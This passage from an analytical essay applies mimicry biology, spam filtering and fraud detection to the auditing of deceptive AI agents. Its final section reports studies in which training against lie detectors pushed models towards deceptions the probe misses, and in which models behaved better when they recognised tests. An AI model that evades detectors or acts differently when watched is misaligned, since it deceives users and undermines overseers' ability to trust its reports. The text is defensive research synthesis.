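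Frequency dependence can also show up over time in one place. Shine, Brown and Goiran (*Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, 2022) surveyed harmless sea snakes near Nouméa in New Caledonia for 18 years. The snakes come in three colour forms, and each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare. Mimicry predicts this pattern, though a survey can't show that predators caused it as directly as an experiment could.

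### Birds that taste before they eat

A bird can take a cautious bite of an insect before deciding whether to eat it, but a predator can't do that with a coral snake. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on when birds do this. The researchers put out 4,800 mealworms in 12 parks, half in Nanning in southern China and half in Kyoto. They injected the mimics with water and the mimicked prey with bitter quinine, and tied both to small plastic squares of the same colour, so that birds had to taste them to tell them apart. In each city, the share of mimics ranged from 0% in one park to 100% in another, in steps of 20 percentage points.

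Birds most often damaged a mealworm and then left it when mimics made up 40% or 60% of the prey. He et al. propose that a bird gains little from tasting when nearly all the prey are bitter or nearly all are harmless, because it already knows what to expect.

The result depends partly on how rejection is measured. As a share of the mealworms that birds attacked, rejection peaked at an intermediate proportion of mimics only in Kyoto. In Nanning it was highest with no mimics and fell as mimics became more common, as it would if birds tasted whatever they attacked and left the bitter ones. Each city also had only one park for each proportion of mimics, so it is hard to separate the effect of the mimics from differences between parks. In Kyoto, birds' rejection of harmless control mealworms also varied significantly from park to park. But in the original result both cities peaked at an intermediate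 proportion, which makes coincidence less likely.

The predator's payoffs suggest a slightly different rule. Suppose tasting has no downside and is always accurate. When *p* is below the threshold *k*/(*b* + *k*), the predator would otherwise have left the prey alone, so tasting gains it *pb*. When *p* is above the threshold, tasting saves it from eating bitter prey, which is worth (1 − *p*)*k*. The benefit is greatest exactly at the threshold. The threshold is 50% only if a bitter mealworm harms the bird as much as a harmless one benefits it, and the experiment didn't measure those payoffs.

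This is why, in the earlier example of a company's review budget, another opinion was worth having only for cases near the 1% review threshold, even though uncertainty in the ordinary sense is greatest at a probability of 50%.

### Reed warblers and cuckoos

The clearest case of defences falling as deception became rarer comes from Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, England, where common cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests. The female cuckoo replaces one of the warblers' eggs with a similar-looking egg of her own. When the cuckoo chick hatches, it pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the warblers raise it instead of their own young.

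Reed warblers defend themselves against cuckoos by mobbing the adults, which means approaching and threatening or attacking them, and by rejecting eggs that look wrong. Cuckoos resemble hawks, so a warbler that tries to mob a cuckoo could approach a hawk by mistake and be killed. A warbler that rejects an egg may also remove one of its own.

Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report how the warblers' defences changed as cuckoos declined. Cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests at the site in 1985 and 1% in 2012. The researchers measured mobbing by placing stuffed or wooden cuckoos at nests, and egg rejection by adding painted model eggs. In the 1980s, 96% of pairs mobbed the decoy cuckoos, but by 2012 fewer than half did.

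| Model egg | Rejected, 1985–86 | Rejected, 1997 | Rejected, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the warblers' own eggs | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Like their own eggs | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Like their own, after a model cuckoo appeared at the nest | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures, with mobbing falling from 90% to 38% and rejection of unlike eggs from 61% to 11%. These may be values from a fitted trend.)

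The last row suggests that the warblers lost a specific response to cuckoos as well as a general readiness to reject eggs. In the 1980s, seeing a cuckoo made them much more suspicious of an egg that looked like their own. By 1997 this reaction had disappeared. Thorogood and Davies suggest that fewer warblers had experienced cuckoos as a threat. The birds still mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they hadn't simply become less aggressive, though these comparisons involve only 11 to 24 pairs each.

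The change was too fast to be mainly genetic. Individual warblers can adjust their defences within a lifetime, and pairs were more likely to defend themselves if parasitism was high when they laid their eggs. That relationship comes largely from comparing different years. Within 1985 and 1986 alone, the trend in egg rejection was similar but not statistically significant.

### The rate at which rejecting eggs pays

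Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, calculated when a reed warbler does better to accept every egg if cuckoo eggs resemble its own. A normal nest has four eggs, so a pair that accepts every egg keeps all four if no cuckoo has visited but loses them all if one has.

A pair that tries to reject cuckoo eggs picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. If there is a cuckoo egg in the nest, a pair that makes this mistake loses all its own eggs. In the other 70% of cases, the pair removes the cuckoo egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. The pair therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, Davies assumes that the pair still makes a mistake 30% of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does, which leaves an average of about 3.6.

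Rejection therefore gains 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest and loses 0.4 in a normal one. If *p* is the share of nests that are parasitised, the two balance when 1.75*p* = 0.4(1 − *p*), or

*p* = 0.4 / (1.75 + 0.4) ≈ 19%

Rejecting is better than accepting when the parasitism rate is above 17%, using 3.64 eggs for a normal nest rather than the rounded 3.6. As with the predator's threshold, this is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a correct alarm. At the 1985 parasitism rate of 24%, a pair that rejects ends up with about 3.2 eggs and one that accepts with 3.0. At 1%, a pair that rejects ends up with 3.6 and one that accepts with 4.0. Accepting is also better at 6%, which Davies gives as the average rate in Britain.

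The 19% critical rate doesn't directly explain why warblers stopped rejecting eggs unlike their own, since they should make fewer mistakes with those. If they picked the wrong egg only 5% of the time and the other costs stayed the same, the critical rate would be about 2.5%. A more accurate detector makes checking worthwhile at a lower base rate, as it did for the company in the inspection game. By 1995–97, parasitism at Wicken Fen had fallen to between 2% and 6%, and most of the drop in rejection had already happened.

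Defences that have lapsed can return quickly. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, found that reed warblers mobbed cuckoos more after watching their neighbours do so. Watching neighbours mob a parrot had no such effect, so the birds seem to learn which enemy to attack. The defence can spread this way only if some neighbours still recognise cuckoos. At Wicken Fen a minority still defended themselves in 2012, and Thorogood and Davies note that a few birds do so even where there are no cuckoos.

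### When behaviour doesn't follow the base rate

Some defences adjust more slowly, or not at all. Within each breeding season at Wicken Fen, warblers rejected fewer odd eggs as the weeks passed, but Thorogood and Davies found no such decline in mobbing. One of a company's safeguards could likewise weaken after a period with little deception while another stays the same.

Great reed warblers in Hungary, a related species, rejected cuckoo eggs about as often as they had seven decades earlier. Deception is still common there, so the birds have had no reason to reject fewer eggs. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* reports that cuckoos still parasitise 50% to 70% of their nests.

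The kingsnakes of the North Carolina Sandhills are harder to explain. Nobody has collected a coral snake there since 1960, so all the ringed snakes are now probably harmless, and we would expect predators to attack them. Yet Akcali and Pfennig found in *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction* (2014) that the kingsnakes had come to resemble coral snakes more closely. They compared 27 kingsnakes collected between the 1970s and the 2010s with five old coral snake specimens. Kingsnakes in Florida, where coral snakes survive, showed no significant change, and neither did the Sandhills' corn snakes, which aren't mimics. The sample is small, and they left out one outlier, so I would treat the trend as suggestive.

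Akcali and Pfennig's explanation is that predators have kept a caution that evolved when coral snakes were present but scarce. Those predators spared only exact mimics, and if their descendants still do, kingsnakes that are poorer mimics will keep getting eaten. The researchers call this "evolutionary momentum" and expect the mimicry to break down eventually. The caution is probably inborn, which would let it last this long. A predator can't learn from a fatal bite, and it loses only a meal by avoiding a harmless snake. *Do Mimic Hoverflies Spatially Match Their Bumblebee Models?* notes that predators that have to learn which prey to avoid also forget if they meet the dangerous species too rarely.

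Mimics also live in many places where the theory predicts they won't. In *Mimics without models*, Pfennig and Mullen (2010) informally surveyed 12 pairs of mimics and mimicked species among North American snakes and butterflies. In 10 of them, the mimic's range extended beyond the other species' range. The mimics aren't necessarily safe there. Some may have spread from areas where they are protected, or the dangerous species may have retreated, and the colours may have other uses. A form of deception can therefore persist for a while where it no longer benefits the deceiver.

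Researchers also disagree about whether mimics harm the dangerous species they copy. In the standard account they do, because predators that have eaten harmless lookalikes become more willing to attack the real thing. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which this harm can largely disappear. If there is plenty of other food, predators don't need to find out which brightly coloured prey are safe, so they leave them all alone. By the same reasoning, false progress reports would do the most damage to honest AI agents when customers have to rely on such reports and start doubting all of them.

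### What carries over to AI audits

The second prediction, about dangerous species, also applies to audits. Just as a predator may avoid even a poor mimic of a coral snake, an auditor who would be sued for wrongly accusing a developer may leave even fairly crude deception alone. A private request for records removes much of the deceptive developer's protection, just as a bird's cautious bite removes much of a mimic's.

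The reed warblers also show how a defence can decay without anyone deciding to abandon it. But their defences weakened after cuckoos had declined for other reasons, possibly a shortage of caterpillars or worse conditions in Africa, so losing those defences did the birds little harm. An AI company's checks may be what keeps deception rare, so relaxing them could do more damage. Wicken Fen is therefore evidence that defences weaken when deception becomes rare, but not that weaker defences make deception more common.

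The warblers respond to seeing cuckoos, not to the number of cuckoo eggs. A female cuckoo spends less than ten seconds at the nest, and Thorogood and Davies point out that selection favours cuckoos that give hosts fewer warning signs. A company that sets its review budget by the number of known incidents has the same weakness, because known incidents can fall when deception becomes harder to see. This is another reason to use random reviews, and to plant cases that test whether staff still respond to a clear warning, which the warblers also stopped doing.

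Training differs from natural selection in ways that limit the analogy. Evolution acts on whichever animals survive, while a developer chooses which outputs to reward, can test a model before release and can withdraw it afterwards. Developers could therefore correct mistakes far faster than the predators in the Sandhills, which seem to have kept an outdated rule for half a century. If they choose rewards badly, they could also produce new forms of deception faster than any cuckoo could evolve them. Predators and warblers also suffer from their own errors, but a company may not, because much of the harm from missed deception falls on its users.

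The biggest difference is that individual animals vary more than copies of an AI model do. Frequency dependence works gradually in animals because a successful form has to spread through a varied population over generations. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and tend to behave alike in the same situation. Suppose 1% of a service's sessions offer an opportunity to deceive, and the company replaces a model that never takes it with one that always does. Deception would go from zero to 10,000 cases per million sessions on the day of the release. Reed warblers had years to adjust to changes in the number of cuckoos, but a company that had cut its reviews because the old model was honest would need to restore them before releasing the new model.

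## What spam filtering and fraud detection show about adaptive deceivers

Spammers and card thieves change their methods in response to the detectors that catch them, whereas the cuckoos at Wicken Fen declined for reasons largely unrelated to the warblers' defences. Email providers and banks have dealt with this adaptation for decades. Spam and card fraud also have very different base rates, which helps separate the effects of rarity from those of adaptation.

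The security company Kaspersky (2026) reports, from its own products' data, that spam made up 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. Payment fraud is rare, at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion of that, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025).

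The fraud rate depends on which payments are counted. In Cyprus, where fraud is relatively low, about 0.01% of card payments were fraudulent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Online payments are riskier. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues found fraud in about 0.2% of the European online card payments they studied, which were made between 2013 and 2015.

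The detector from the first worked example catches 95% of deceptive cases and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision would be about 99% on spam, 16% on those online payments and 0.9% on card payments in Cyprus.

### Blocking an email and investigating a payment

A spam filter can need a high threshold even if nearly all its alarms would be correct at a low one, because it usually acts without a human check and the recipient may never notice that an important email is missing. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes an early filter that blocked a message only if its estimated probability of being spam was above 99.9%. An executive at one filtering company argued that blocking even a little legitimate email defeats the purpose, because users then have to search their spam folders.

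If blocking an honest email is 100 times as bad as delivering a spam one, the cost rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 122 when 45% of email is spam. For a bank in Cyprus deciding whether to investigate a card payment, the required ratio is slightly lower, about 100, if a catch is worth 101 reviews, as in the earlier examples. The bank can act on weaker evidence even though fraud is some 4,500 times rarer than spam, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review, while a spam filter's false alarm may make someone miss an important message.

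Banks also block some payments outright. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system with five layers of control. The payment terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and fixed rules then reject payments that are clearly fraudulent. These rules must raise very few false alarms, because each false alarm turns away an honest customer. Further rules and a trained classifier score the payments that go through, and investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious ones.

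The final alert threshold depends on how many alerts investigators have time to check. One dataset in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study covers 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. At a base rate of 0.2%, about 350 of those would be fraudulent, and investigators can check only a few alerts a day. The researchers therefore judge a detector by its precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be compromised. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 are compromised, precision is 40%. But if only 50 cards were compromised that day, no detector could have scored above 50%, so the researchers also divide precision by that maximum, which gives 80%. Without this adjustment, a fall in fraud would make the detector look worse.

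### A filter that anticipates the sender

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. The sender gains when a spam message gets through but loses something with each change to the message. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and it loses more by blocking honest email than by letting spam through.

The game starts with an ordinary filter trained on unmodified messages. For each spam message the filter would block, the sender finds the easiest set of changes that would get it delivered, and makes them if delivery is worth the effort. The filter then calculates which messages the sender would have changed, and how, and updates its probabilities.

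Suppose a particular email makes up 2 in 100,000 honest messages and 1 in a million spam messages. It is 20 times as common among honest mail, so the ordinary filter delivers it. But suppose it is also the easiest disguise for 1 in 1,000 spam messages. Once the senders of those messages adopt it, the email is about 50 times as common among spam as among honest mail. With the paper's lowest penalty for false alarms, and with spam at 17% of messages, blocking is worthwhile when an email is more than about 28 times as common among spam, so the updated filter blocks this one.

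The paper tests this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one version, the sender could only add words, and in another, only replace words with synonyms. The table gives the results with the lowest penalty.

| Filter | What the sender did | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest messages blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
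| Anticipates the sender | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Replaced words | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates the sender | Replaced words | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed about 20% of spam before the sender adapted and all of it afterwards. The filter that anticipated the sender's added words missed no more than the ordinary filter had at first. It also raised fewer false alarms, because a sender who disguises spam rarely sends it undisguised, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be honest.

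This is close to a best case for the filter. It had exact information about which changes the sender could make and how much each would reduce the sender's payoff, and the simulated sender made no allowance for a filter that anticipated those changes. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. When senders could add words, the two sides never reached a stable state, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that senders added as a disguise became signs of spam, so senders dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and senders went back to them. Each side was responding to the other's last move, whereas in the equilibrium of an inspection game neither side can gain by changing its strategy. A company that tested its filter after only one round could easily measure it at its better level.

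### Base rates that drift

Fawcett shows that the base rate of spam can vary widely. In one user's email, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Fawcett also built a longer record by combining one person's spam with another's legitimate email from 2002. The weekly share of spam in that record ranged from about 67% to 99%, but this range is only illustrative because no single person received the mixture.

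A rise in spam's share of mail from 32% to 90% multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 19. A message whose content is ten times as common in spam as in honest mail has an 82% chance of being spam on the day with the least spam, and a 99% chance on the day with the most. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the filter should deliver the message on the first day and block it on the second. Correcting the scores for the new base rate would make it do so, but only if it has a current estimate of that rate. Fawcett suggests averaging recent rates, with more weight on the latest ones, though this would lag behind a sudden change.

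In 2002, spam surged around the world after many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mostly in Korea and China. The content of spam also changes in bursts. Words such as "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" predicted little until a wave of scam emails made them strong signs of spam. Fawcett concludes that researchers should test filters over a range of base rates, because one filter may do better than another when 80% of email is spam but worse when 40% is.

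### Labels that come late, mostly for suspicious cases

A bank usually learns of a fraudulent payment from its investigators or from the customer, who may take a long time to notice and dispute the charge. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a system in which only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a payment counts as genuine if nobody disputes it for long enough, such as a month. Any fraud that both the detector and the customer missed then enters the training data labelled as genuine.

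Investigators provide labels faster, but only for payments that already looked suspicious. A detector trained on these labels learns little about the kinds of fraud it misses. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) notes the same bias. Giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble ordinary payments is a standard remedy, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that it didn't work on investigators' labels. They instead trained one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the complete but older ones, then averaged the two scores. They report that this worked well in tests on more than 75 million payments.

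Random reviews would remove the bias, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider them unrealistic for banks, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) argues that a bank needs random reviews before it lets a detector approve payments automatically. Even random reviews aren't enough if labels arrive late. Suppose a bank has approved some payments and doesn't yet know how any of them turned out. Its records would look the same whether all the payments were honest or all were fraudulent, so the records alone can't guarantee a low error rate. To get a guarantee, the bank has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

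Deng's method makes this limit explicit. It takes an upper bound on the error rate from random reviews and adds an allowance that grows with the age of the labels. Suppose the bank will accept fraud in at most 1% of approved payments and assumes the rate rises by no more than 0.01 percentage points a day. If the labels are 30 days old on average, the allowance is 0.3 points, and the bank must show from its reviews that the rate was below 0.7%. For a single test at 95% confidence, this takes about 430 reviews with no fraud found, compared with about 300 if the labels were immediate. If the labels are 100 days old on average, the allowance reaches 1%, and no number of reviews is enough.

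The method also needs many human reviews. In simulations on three sets of financial data, they equalled between 24% and 46% of all cases, even when Deng assumed no drift. A service with a million sessions a day couldn't review nearly that share, so it would have to accept a higher error limit or make stronger assumptions about how quickly behaviour can change.

### The fraud that survives

When a safeguard blocks the easy cases, the remaining ones are harder to detect. Europe's rules on strong customer authentication require two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, for many electronic payments. The European Banking Authority says this still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. But criminals increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves, and those customers pass every identity check. Payment Expert reports that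 this kind of fraud accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, a sharp increase on the year before.

Fraud is also more common where the checks are weaker. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that the card fraud rate was 17 times as high when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. This may be partly because payments abroad are riskier anyway. But criminals were also targeting payments within Europe that were exempt from the rules, which suggests that they look for payments with weaker checks.

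A new fraud detector can look much better in testing than in use if existing safeguards already stop most of the frauds it would catch. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 frauds, and authentication stops 900 of them. The new detector would catch 95% of those 900 but only 40% of the other 100. If the bank tests it on all 1,000, it catches 89.5%. In use, it receives only the 100 that got past authentication, so it catches 40%. The bank should test the detector on cases that the existing safeguards let through, but it has the fewest labels for those cases.

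Safeguards can also interfere with measurement. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, collects reports of emails that try to steal passwords and other personal information. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the end of 2025 recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns than in the previous quarter, but only 4% fewer phishing attacks. According to the report, email systems were preventing users from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG, so much of the recorded drop in spam may be due to missing reports.

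### Scammers have false alarms too

Deceivers also have to find rare cases. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) considers a scammer who can send emails almost for free but has to spend time on everyone who replies. Some of these people eventually pay. The rest are false alarms, because the scammer spends time on them and gets nothing.

Let *d* be the share of potential targets who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. If the scammer pursues a share *t* of those who would pay and a share *f* of those who wouldn't, the average return per potential target is

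*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*

Pursuing everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Otherwise the scammer has to pick targets and becomes choosier as *d* falls, just as a company raises its alarm threshold when deception becomes rarer.

Herley gives an example in which *G* is nine times *C* and the scammer can rank targets with an AUROC of 0.9.

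| Share who would pay | Of those, share pursued | Of the others, share pursued | Victims per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 18.2% | 818 |
| 1% | 34.0% | 1.3% | 34 |

When the share of people who would pay falls tenfold, the number of victims falls 24-fold and, by the formula above, the scammer's profit falls about 32-fold. Most of those who would pay escape because the scammer can't find them cheaply enough.

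Herley uses this to explain why scammers mention Nigeria, which appeared in 51% of the emails in one online collection. Most people recognise the story and ignore it, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, but the scammer would waste time on people who became suspicious before sending any money.

Herley's explanation is plausible but untested. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may copy an easy, familiar format and mostly fail, while a few others make more money with different stories.

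By the same arithmetic, sending scammers more false leads could deter them. Suppose 100 people reply to a scam and 5 of them would pay. Each payment is worth 50, and pursuing someone who won't pay costs 1. Pursuing everyone brings in 250 and costs 95, for a profit of 155. If volunteers send another 200 replies that the scammer can't tell from real ones, the cost rises to 295 and the scammer loses 45. Herley calculates that the effect is strongest when victims are already rare. It would be much weaker if the scammer used software to answer replies, because each false lead would then cost almost nothing.

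An AI agent can write a false report with almost no effort, so false leads would deter it only if they carried a penalty. An AI company could plant such leads as test tasks in which deception appears to benefit the agent but the company is certain to catch it. In the inspection game with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the expected gain from deception falls to zero when a fifth of the apparent opportunities are tests. If 10,000 of a million daily sessions offer a real opportunity, the company would need 2,500 tests a day, compared with 200,000 reviews if it chose sessions at random. But this works only if the model responds to the risk and can't recognise the tests. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests when asked.

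### When the attacker knows the threshold

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can plan around it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models this for a city's water network. The attacker tampers with the network's pressure sensors, which does more damage at hours when people use more water. A lower threshold detects the attack sooner but raises more false alarms. The defender chooses the threshold first, and the attacker then uses knowledge of it to pick the most damaging hour to begin.

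If the defender must keep one threshold all day, the best one detects an attack after six hours. The attacker starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage before being caught. False alarms bring the defender's total loss to 181.86.

If the defender can change the threshold during the day, with each change adding 10 to the loss, the best schedule keeps the detector very insensitive until hour 11, very sensitive from hour 12 to hour 15, and slightly less sensitive after that. The attacker knows this schedule too, but can do at most 39 units of damage. The total loss falls by 24%, to 138.88, because damage falls by 60 while false alarms and threshold changes together add 17 more to the loss than false alarms did before.

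The schedule doesn't need to be secret, because the improvement comes from making the detector most sensitive when an attack would do the most harm. If each change of threshold costs 45 or more, the advantage disappears and the defender does best to keep one threshold. These figures come from a simulation of one day's water use, so they are better evidence for the principle than for the size of the benefit. Ghafouri and colleagues leave random thresholds, which an attacker couldn't fully predict, to future work.

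An AI company could apply the same principle by watching more closely when an agent reports on safety tests or handles money. It would need to know in advance which sessions these are. They are harder to predict than water demand, which follows a daily pattern, because an agent's routine coding task can turn into a report on a safety test partway through.

### What AI auditors share with banks, and what they lack

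AI auditors also face deception that changes in response to detection, although the change comes from training and new model releases rather than from a deliberate choice like a spammer's. Their labels can also arrive late. A customer may discover only weeks later, when the software fails, that an agent never ran the tests. If reviewers look mainly at sessions that raised an alarm, their labels will have the same bias as bank investigators' labels.

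But AI auditors have far fewer confirmed cases than people who detect fraud or phishing. At a base rate of 0.2%, the 75 million payments in Dal Pozzolo's study include about 150,000 frauds, and APWG counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025. Transluce's judge found about 86 severe cases of overselling in the SWE-chat sessions. Herley suggests that a scammer might need hundreds of known victims to train a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99, and would struggle to find that many because victims are rare. An auditor trying to detect a rare kind of deception has the same problem.

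AI auditors also can't rely on victims to report what the detector missed. A cardholder can recognise a payment they didn't make, but the recipient of a false progress report may never find out it was false. Suppose a detector catches 50 of 100 deceptive cases. If victims report 45 of the other 50, the organisation knows of 95 cases and estimates that its detector catches 53%. If they report only 2, it knows of 52 and estimates 96%. A company that treated every session without a complaint as honest, as banks do with undisputed payments, would greatly overrate its detector. AI companies therefore need random reviews of unflagged sessions much more than banks do.

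An AI company has one advantage over a bank because it has a record of what the agent did. A bank often has to phone a customer to find out whether a payment was genuine, but an AI company can compare an agent's claim that the tests passed with the output the agent received. It could reliably label false claims of this kind within minutes. Misleading omissions take longer to label, and the company may have to wait for a complaint before it can label a claim about work outside the logged system.

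## How AI models respond to detectors

Spammers rewrite emails to get them past filters. Training can similarly leave an AI model deceiving in ways that a detector misses, even if the model never planned to evade it. A developer's options depend on how the behaviour arose.

### What "incentive" means for a model

In an inspection game, an agent has an incentive to deceive if it expects to gain from it. A higher risk of getting caught can change its decision. For an AI model, "incentive" can refer to two different processes.

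One way a model can respond to a detector is through training. The developer scores the model's responses, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely. If a detector influences the scores, the model can become more honest, or harder to catch, without knowing about the detector. In this case, "incentive" is shorthand for whatever behaviour the scores reinforce, much as biologists say that selection favours exact mimics.

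A model may also infer that someone is watching and choose its response accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but in roughly 8% after researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested. The suppression may have had other effects, and the tests cover more than deception, so 8% isn't a base rate for deception in ordinary use. But the increase suggests that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests.

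Announcing a higher review rate can influence a model only if the model learns of the announcement and takes it into account. A penalty in training works without this awareness, but only on behaviour that somebody scored. After release, catching a model in a lie doesn't change its weights unless the developer uses the case in later training. The penalty *F* in the inspection game may therefore be zero for a released model that doesn't reason about being caught.

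### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave studied what happens when lie detectors are used in training. They built 65,000 scenarios in which an AI assistant has awkward information, such as a log of an internal fault, and a user asks a related question. Each scenario comes with one honest and one deceptive answer. They used 5% of the scenarios to train a probe, then ran it on the answers in most of the rest.

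Simulated labellers chose the better answer in each pair. Answers that the probe flagged went to an expert who recognises deception, and the others went to a cheap labeller who prefers the deceptive answer. An honest answer was worth 1 point, and a deceptive one was worth 2 if the probe missed it and −1 if the probe flagged it. The choices were partly random, so a deceptive answer beat the honest one about 73% of the time when the probe missed it and about 12% when the probe flagged it. A reward model learned to predict these choices. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then generated answers, and training reinforced those that the reward model scored highly.

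In the inspection game's terms, an undetected lie gains 1 point over honesty and a detected one loses 2. The minimum catch rate needed to deter lying should therefore be 1/(1 + 2), or a third. In the experiments it was about twice that. When the probe's true-positive rate was below about 70%, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of them escaped the probe. In one run with a true-positive rate of 57%, 93% of answers were deceptive. In another, with a rate of 95%, 8% were deceptive, compared with 22% for the original model.

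Catching a third of lies would be enough only if every lie were equally likely to be caught. Training shifted the model towards lies that the probe misses, so its lies were far less likely than average to be caught. A high true-positive rate makes this shift harder because it leaves few undetected lies to learn from. In a variant of the experiment, the reward model recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the probe caught around 60% of all lies, but only about 35% when it caught 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this alone explains why deception jumps so abruptly.

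Deception also depended on the training method. When the model learned directly from the fixed pairs instead of trying out its own answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates. Developers can also penalise a model for moving far from its starting behaviour. With a true-positive rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected.

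Many of the lies that the detector missed still scored well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught some of them but also caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training so that developers can check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models make better probes possible, but they may also learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested a wider range of sizes, with five Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. It let each model move roughly the same distance from its starting behaviour.

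When the probe's true-positive rate was 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. These shares can be well above 1% because the true-positive rate applies to lies in the training data. The study counted undetected deception in the trained model's own answers, which it checked at a stricter threshold. Undetected deception clearly declined with model size for Llama at true-positive rates of 80% or more, and for Qwen at 90% or more.

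Some of the difference existed before the training, when the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models often invent details. The largest Llama model also had only one run at each setting. The study is good evidence that this kind of oversight need not get worse as models grow, but weaker evidence that size itself makes it work.

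Training can also make deception harder for other judges to recognise. *Scaling Trends* compared two versions of its automatic judge on 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. For the original model, the versions disagreed about 27 answers, and a person found 9 of these deceptive. After the model was trained with a detector that had a true-positive rate of 70%, they disagreed about 33, and the person found 28 deceptive. The less strict version had missed all 28, or 14% of the trained model's answers.

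### Rejecting flagged answers without an expert

To save money, a developer could penalise every answer that raises an alarm without asking an expert. In Cundy and Gleave's example, this saves 48,600 expert labels. But an honest answer that raises a false alarm then also scores −1. Honest answers earn 1 − 2*f* on average and deceptive ones 2 − 3*t*, so honesty earns more only if

*t* > (1 + 2*f*) / 3

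The minimum catch rate is 34% when the false-positive rate is 1%, and rises to 67% when the false-positive rate is 50%. As before, this assumes that the model can't learn which lies escape detection.

Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter in practice. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, automatic rejection worked about as well as expert review until the true-positive rate passed 90%. Above that rate, false alarms became common and deception rose again, though much of the rise came from a single run. FAR.AI likewise warns in its summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that automatic rejection matches expert review only while false alarms are few.

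Yet automatic rejection passed one of the paper's own tests despite many false alarms. A probe trained on a different dataset caught 99% of lies but wrongly flagged about half of the honest answers, and undetected deception was about the same as with expert review. This may be because the 99% detection rate was well above the formula's 67% minimum. Every comparison also paired an honest answer with a deceptive one. By the scoring rule, the false alarms would have lowered the share of pairs in which the labels favoured the honest answer from 87% to about 69%, so the labels still rewarded honesty on balance.

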